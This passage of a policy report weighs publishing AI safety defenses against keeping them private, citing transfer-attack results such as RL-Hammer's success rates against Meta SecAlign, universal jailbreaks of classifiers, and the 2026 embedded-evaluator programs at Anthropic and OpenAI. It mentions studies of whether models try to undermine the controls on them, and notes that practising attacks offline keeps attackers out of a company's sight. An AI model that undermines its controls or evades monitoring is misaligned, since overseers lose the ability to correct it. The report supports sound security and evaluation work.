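Chen and colleagues report that defenses built around a model tend to be open, while companies keep the defenses trained into commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro closed. Commercial value may also explain this pattern, because a company can't publish the weights of a trained-in defense without publishing the model it sells. It can still publish the training recipe and apply it to a public model, as Meta did with Llama, so commercial value is a much better reason to withhold a product's weights than to withhold the method.

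Secrecy can also give developers time to repair a defense, which was part of the case for keeping Glaze's source code private. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports a narrower request from OpenAI, whose September 2026 principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The need for repair time justifies a delay, most strongly when the developer can repair every copy in use. Anthropic can replace a classifier on its own servers, but nobody can recall a cloaked picture or a downloaded checkpoint. If no fix is coming, secrecy may only prolong people's reliance on a weak defense.

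The worry about malicious actors is most concrete for training data, such as the harmful answers about weapons used to train Anthropic's classifiers. But Sharma and colleagues don't give this as their reason for withholding that data. The worry doesn't justify withholding everything, since a developer can remove the most sensitive material, as Li and colleagues did, or release code without any data.

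The evidence that releasing a defense is a burden comes from testers' accounts, not from developers explaining why they refused. Sabre's developers had a long dispute with a single tester, and most of the code that the *AutoAdvExBench* team tried did not run. Licensing adds complications when a defense builds on someone else's model. Meta SecAlign, for example, is released under the Llama 3 community license, a custom commercial license. These burdens are modest compared with the work of developing a defense, and a developer can publish files without promising to support them.

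### Whether attacks on a public copy work on the real system

The security case for private weights depends mostly on transfer. McKenzie and colleagues make this argument as outside attackers, so it too comes from critics rather than from a company explaining its own decision. Anthropic briefly cites system security, which is compatible with a fear of transfer, but it doesn't mention transfer.

If the public copy is identical to the deployed classifier and both receive text in the same format, an attack that gets past one will get past the other. The result is less predictable when they differ in size, training data or instructions. A fair estimate of the harm from a release has to compare attacks that use it with the best attack available without it. When Wen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer against undefended Llama 8B alone, its attack success rate (ASR) on the 70B version of Meta SecAlign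 was 2%. Adding the small public version of Meta SecAlign to the training raised the ASR to 99%, but adding GPT-4o, whose weights are private, raised it to 70%. The gain of 97 percentage points therefore overstates the case for secrecy, since the public copy added 29 points over what an attacker could reach without it.

These figures don't directly measure what companies fear, because Meta-SecAlign-70B isn't a closed product, and neither is the stand-in on which a transferred attack by McKenzie and colleagues succeeded 33% of the time. Casper and colleagues mention transfer attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, but those came from public models in general. None of this evidence measures how often an attack developed on a published defense succeeds against a commercial system with a related defense.

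GPT-OSS-Safeguard would be a good starting point for such a test, since Panfilov and colleagues already have attacks that work on the public classifier. Researchers could give two groups of attackers the same number of queries to a product that uses the classifier, but give only one group a copy of the classifier to practice on. The difference between their success rates would show how much the public weights helped.

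Even a low transfer rate could matter, because an attacker can prepare many attacks offline. If each of 50 prepared attacks had an independent 5% chance of working on the product, at least one would work 92% of the time. Attacks that share a method often fail together, so the real figure would probably be lower. But 50 queries are much harder to notice than the roughly 99,000 attempts that RL-Hammer makes on each target during training. The main security benefit of keeping weights private may therefore be that attackers have to practice on the product itself, where the company can see them.

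A developer could try to reduce the risk by publishing a variant of the deployed defense, trained on different data or from a different base model. But if attacks on the variant rarely work on the deployed defense, testers also learn less about the deployed defense by attacking the variant. The developer can partly solve this by privately running the outsiders' attacks on the deployed system and reporting how many succeed, though outsiders then have to trust that report.

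### Conditions that favor release

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) reconciles the belief of many computer-security experts that there is no security through obscurity with the belief of military experts that secrecy is essential. For any disclosure, he asks how much it helps attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness and alerting more of them to it.

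The open-source view is right when disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, and the military view is right when the reverse is true. When disclosure would help both a lot, a defender may do best to share the information only with selected people.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that the lessons of software security hold for AI research. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but the balance depends on whether an adequate defense is possible and whether attackers would have made the same discovery anyway. A vendor can usually patch a faulty line of code, but a weakness that many language models share may have no comparable fix.

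These arguments support releasing a defense when attackers learn little they couldn't get elsewhere, when many defenders can use the findings, and when a fix reaches users quickly. The table applies these conditions to a research checkpoint and a deployed classifier.

| Condition | Llama-3 with circuit breakers | Anthropic's production classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | Little direct access to harmful help, since ordinary Llama-3 was already public; some general knowledge about attacks | Unlimited practice on an exact copy of the system guarding a product |
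| Who can use the findings | Anyone who designs or tests similar defenses | Mainly Anthropic, which controls the system; other companies can use the general lessons |
| How a fix reaches users | The developers publish a new checkpoint, but old copies remain | Anthropic updates its servers |

The case for releasing the circuit-breaker model is strong. Several teams used its weights to find different weaknesses, and slow repairs matter less for a research model that doesn't protect a product.

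Anthropic can repair its classifiers quickly without releasing them, because it can act on private reports of attacks. Quick repairs are therefore a better argument for publishing an attack once the weakness is fixed than for publishing the classifier. Withholding the weights does not prevent all attacks, though, since the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks without them.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard falls between these two cases. Many companies can run it and learn from public tests, but each has to update its own copy after a fix. Attackers can practice on the same weights in the meantime.

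Swire's model is hard to apply with precision because it rates its factors only as high or low. According to a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, one factor, how much an attacker learns from each attack, is harder to estimate than Swire allows. The RL-Hammer results illustrate the difficulty, since a public copy helped the attacker by either 29 or 97 percentage points, depending on what the attacker could have used instead.

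### Access without publication

Developers can share weights with selected testers under an agreement, instead of publishing them or offering only a chat window. Those testers then get the gradients and internal activity that Casper and colleagues find missing from black-box audits. Pandya and colleagues got the earlier SecAlign models from SecAlign's developers and could publish what they found.

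In the hosted arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, testers can compute gradients and study internal states without receiving the weights, if the interface allows it. The developer can log every query, which discourages theft but also lets the developer see attacks before they are finished. Whether the testers may publish depends on their contract.

A delayed release gives outsiders full access later, as in the MNIST challenge. A company could do the same with a classifier it has retired. But if the replacement shares the old one's weaknesses, attackers could still practice on the retired copy.

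OpenAI's arrangements before the 2026 pledges show how much contracts can restrict testers. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it gave outside organizations early checkpoints and, where necessary, models with fewer safeguards. Groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested models with and without safeguards, and several other groups could read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers and says payment never depends on the results.

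The contract excerpts in the same document classify the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several testers have published their work after such a review, but readers can't tell from the published reports what OpenAI refused to approve.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its tests of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, rather than run them. It had fine-tuned the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and considered this too resource-intensive for most outside groups to repeat. The reviewers saw records of the tests and details of the fine-tuning, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations. Such a review can improve a test's design, but it can't detect an unlucky random seed the way rerunning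 the TAR attacks did.

Outside testers also can't answer some questions with weights alone. Apollo Research, which evaluates whether AI models act against their developers' intentions, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. For example, an evaluator might need to know whether a company's monitors cover all the places where it runs a model. Investigating this requires access inside the company, because a downloaded checkpoint doesn't show where the monitors run.

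| Form of access | What testers can do | Whether they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights under agreement | Gradient attacks, fine-tuning and repeated runs on their own machines | Depends on the agreement |
| Hosted white-box access | The gradient and internal-state tests that the interface supports | Depends on the agreement |
| Delayed release | Black-box tests at first, and any test after the release | Yes, for tests on the public files |
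| OpenAI's 2025 program for outside testers | Tests of early checkpoints, sometimes with fewer safeguards or visible reasoning | With OpenAI's written approval |
| Evaluators inside the company | Tests of selected models, plus study of internal records and procedures | Varies; the company can often require redactions |

### What came of the September 2026 pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". By late November, Anthropic had given one organization close to that level of access, while OpenAI had announced more limited pilot projects.

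Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without the architecture, METR might not be able to run a full white-box test of Anthropic's newest jailbreak defense, whose probe reads internal states from all of Claude's layers.

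Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators can do | Whether they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | Broader investigations with more information | Without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge |
| Third, used by METR | Investigations with employee-like access | On terms similar to the second tier |

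SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its work is therefore closer to the subject of the Constitutional Classifiers than METR's is, but it has weaker access and publication rights. Anthropic said it would consider expanding both after the review.

Another evaluator, Accenture, has a potential conflict of interest. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

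Redaction can greatly limit a report even when the evaluator reaches its own conclusions. METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and described the kinds of evidence that were missing.

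ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He also said the project was separate from the embedded-evaluator program and had begun well before it. The report therefore did not result from the September pledge, but it is still evidence of how Anthropic approaches redaction.

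OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the project. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems among these resources. Such access could allow much deeper tests than a public interface, but each assessor gets only part of it.

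Apollo's project comes close to testing a defense. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says six of its employees will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether such reasoning would be detectable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for the two reports Apollo plans to publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

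METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, using checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitors, which screen for misbehavior much as a safeguard classifier screens for misuse. Mother Jones points out in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the alignment assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

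Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will be able to test at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about such models. OpenAI can also request redactions from the public report, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version. Transluce isn't taking payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

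Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire may well find problems that are useful to know about, but its project is less of an outside check than the other three.

These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak with employees who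 aren't on the approved list.

The difference between this kind of access and a public release is greatest when people dispute a result. Qi and colleagues could rerun the attacks on TAR because they had the checkpoint. If OpenAI disputes a finding by Apollo or METR, other researchers can't settle the matter by rerunning the test on the same internal checkpoint unless OpenAI gives them access too.
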